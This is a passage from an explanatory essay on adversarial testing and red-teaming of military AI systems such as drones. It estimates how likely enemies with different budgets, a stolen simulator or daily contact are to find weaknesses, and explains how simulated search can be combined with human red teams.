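The unlimited worst case is the stolen keys. With a budget of $10 million, it is the decoys. Now suppose that 70% of likely enemies can spend $1 million, 25% can spend $10 million and 5% can spend $100 million, and that each chooses the most damaging attack it can afford. The expected loss is

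0.70 × 4 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.05 trucks

Repairing the GPS flaw lowers this to 2.25, because the poorest enemies have no other attack. Repairing the weakness to decoys lowers it only to 4.3, because the middle group switches to false GPS signals. Protecting the keys lowers it only to 4.9. The GPS repair therefore comes first, although false GPS signals do the least damage of the three attacks.

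This order depends on the guess about who the opponent is. If the shares were 10%, 30% and 60%, protecting the keys would help most. Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty about an opponent: what will happen once both sides have acted, what the opponent wants and knows, and how the opponent makes decisions. Experiments can reduce the first kind, but estimates of the other two rest mainly on judgement.

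Banks and colleagues object that worst-case planning is "pessimistic and expensive", because many enemies are not that ruthless or calculating. The National Academies report acknowledges that its three-stage model is very conservative, but describes this as good management.

The worst case within limits is the best of the three for choosing tests, because the price of a jammer is easier to estimate than what an enemy is thinking. Testers can repeat the search at several budgets to see how much damage an enemy could do with each. A probability distribution over enemy types is more useful after testing, when engineers decide what to repair first, provided they check whether the order changes under other reasonable guesses about those probabilities.

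### Advantages on each side

Testers can read the code, reset the simulator, repeat a run a million times and measure how close each run came to failure. An enemy in the field usually sees only whether an attack worked, so they can't use near misses to guide their search for a weakness.

The tester ought to find every weakness, because an enemy needs to find only one. Suppose a system has 40 weaknesses, and the tester has a 95% chance of finding each one independently. The chance of finding all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

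That does not make the search pointless. If an enemy has a 20% chance of finding each weakness and nobody has repaired any, the enemy will almost certainly find at least one. If engineers repair everything the tester finds, the enemy can use a weakness only if the tester missed it and the enemy found it. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for each weakness, so the chance that the enemy finds at least one is

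1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

This assumes the two searches are independent. If both sides use similar methods, the enemy is less likely to find a failure the tester missed. An enemy who searches differently is more dangerous, so testers gain more from adding a different method than from running the first one longer.

The calculation also assumes prompt repairs. By 22 May 2026, open-source developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many reports were recent, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but some developers asked the company to slow its reporting. If the makers of the system with 40 weaknesses repaired the same share of those the tester found, the enemy's chance of finding at least one would still be above 99.9%. A military may do better with its own code than volunteers do with theirs, but it may have to recall vehicles or repeat flight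 tests before a repair takes effect.

An enemy can also study the finished system before choosing an attack, while the tester has to prepare for many possible attacks. An enemy who watches the real system can learn things about actual sensors, weather and crews that the simulator may get wrong. An enemy who captures one can test attacks on it in private, much as KataGo's attackers could run its network as often as they liked.

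Deception adds to this advantage. An enemy can use the same simple tactics for months, so that testers build them into the simulator, while saving a different tactic for a more important battle.

AI speeds up both searches. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports a measurable change in how fast people find and exploit software flaws. Which side gains more depends largely on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find. According to Riley, fully automated attacks leave more traces for now, which makes them easier to detect.

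### An enemy with a copy of the simulator

If an enemy steals a good copy of the simulator, including the drone's software, and relies on it completely, both sides search the same set of moves. The first premise of the strong claim then holds, and the outcome depends on how much each side searches and when.

The tester searches for three months before the drone enters service. The enemy has a quarter of the tester's computing power but searches throughout the drone's five years of service. That equals 15 months of searching at the tester's rate, five times what the tester did.

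Suppose the tester needs one month on average to find a certain weakness, with the same chance of success at every moment. The chance of missing it for three months is e⁻³ ≈ 5%. If the weakness is still there, the enemy is almost certain to find it in those five years, so the enemy has about a 5% chance of being able to use it. If the tester keeps searching during that time, the tester is four times as likely as the enemy to find it first, which cuts the enemy's chance to about 1%. The table adds a weakness that is harder to find and assumes that repairs are immediate.

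| Average time the tester needs to find the weakness | Enemy's chance if the tester stops | Enemy's chance if the tester continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 1% |
| 30 months | 36% | 17% |

Three months of testing protects well against weaknesses that are easy to find, but does little against those that are hard to find. Continuing the search after the drone enters service halves the risk from the hard-to-find weaknesses, but many test programmes stop when service begins.

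The simulator's errors also affect an enemy who uses it to search for attacks. Some attacks that work in the simulator will fail against a real drone, and the enemy may learn this only in combat, while the tester can try them on a range first.

### An enemy with daily contact

Suppose the enemy has no simulator but meets the drones every day. Its soldiers try one new trick a day, such as hanging nets, lighting fires or moving among a herd of cattle. In 300 days they make 300 attempts, and a search in a simulator might make that many in minutes.

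If one trick in 50 works, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

If only one in a million works, the chance of finding it is 0.03%. The soldiers will therefore miss a weakness that depends on a rare combination of events, the kind a search agent is good at finding. But they are likely to find simple tricks that nobody put in the simulator.

Opponents also have to recognise that a trick worked. If a drone turns back for unrelated reasons on 10% of its flights, one retreat is weak evidence that smoke drove it away. Three retreats in three attempts would happen by chance only once in 1,000 times, so a few more days of attempts are enough to tell.

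The soldiers' experiments also give the tester information, provided that the drones record their sensor data and somebody examines it. If a drone behaves oddly near smoke, engineers can add smoke to the simulator the next day, and the search agent can look for the worst place and time to light a fire. The side that learns faster has the advantage. An enemy who understands this will stop using a trick once it has worked and save it for later.

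A tester's search is a much better substitute for an enemy with a stolen simulator than for soldiers who encounter the drone daily, although the enemy with the simulator seems more sophisticated. A real enemy may combine the two approaches, using a captured drone to find promising attacks and daily contact to check them.

### Claims that survive

Search cannot fully stand in for an intelligent opponent, but several weaker claims are well supported. If testers find a failure in simulation and confirm it on the real system, an opponent could exploit it by causing the conditions that trigger it or, if it can't cause them, by waiting for them to occur. This holds even if the simulator is incomplete and the search is poor.

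Search can also show that a new version resists a given attack better than the old one. It can make attacks harder by exposing the weaknesses that are easiest to find, so that developers can fix them. These claims hold even if the enemy doesn't behave like the search agent.

A search that finds no failures supports only a limited statement, such as "This search, with these moves and this budget, found no failure in version 4.2." Testers should add the date, because a later search tool may find a failure that this one missed.

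### Combining search with human red teams

People acting as the opponent can supply what the simulator lacks. The National Academies report describes red teaming as a fairly inexpensive way for decision makers to learn what they have overlooked about an opponent, but cautions that it only reveals weaknesses and does not show how to divide money among defences. Search can help with that decision by measuring how much damage each weakness allows at each budget.

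Human red teams have blind spots of their own. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017) lists biases that affect military judgement. People tend to test only the idea they would like to accept, and those who know a subject well find it hard to see it as a newcomer would. For example, an engineer who knows that a drone ignores cattle may never think of hiding soldiers among them.

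A sensible approach is for people who know the enemy but not the drone's software to suggest attacks and for engineers to add them to the simulator. The search agent then combines the attacks and varies their timing. Twelve attacks form 66 pairs, and if each attack can start at any of ten moments, there are 6,600 versions to try. A test range running five trials a day would need more than three and a half years to try them all, but a fast simulator could finish in an afternoon. People then discard the versions that no enemy could carry out and stage the most damaging of the rest with real equipment.

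Testers should also keep a second human team away from the search results, because its findings can measure how much the search missed. Suppose the search found 30 weaknesses and the second team found 10, of which 6 were among the 30. The search had therefore found about 60% of the weaknesses that people could find. If the two sets of findings are independent, the total number of weaknesses is roughly

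30 × 10 / 6 = 50

People and search together found 34 failures, which leaves about 16 that neither has found. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it will be too low if people and search tend to find the same failures.

The four weaknesses that only the people found are the most useful part of the exercise. For each one, engineers can check whether the simulator lacked the move, responded to it wrongly or did not count the result as a failure. If none of these is the cause, the search agent could have found the weakness but missed it. Each cause calls for a different repair to the test.

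All this requires experienced staff. The Atlantic Council also calls for red-teaming military AI, and warns that testing practices and training have fallen behind the technology, leaving a gap that enemies will exploit. In War on the Rocks (2025), a group including the Pentagon's last two directors of operational testing urged the Pentagon to combine new tools with human expertise. Many of its most experienced civilian testers were losing their jobs at the time.
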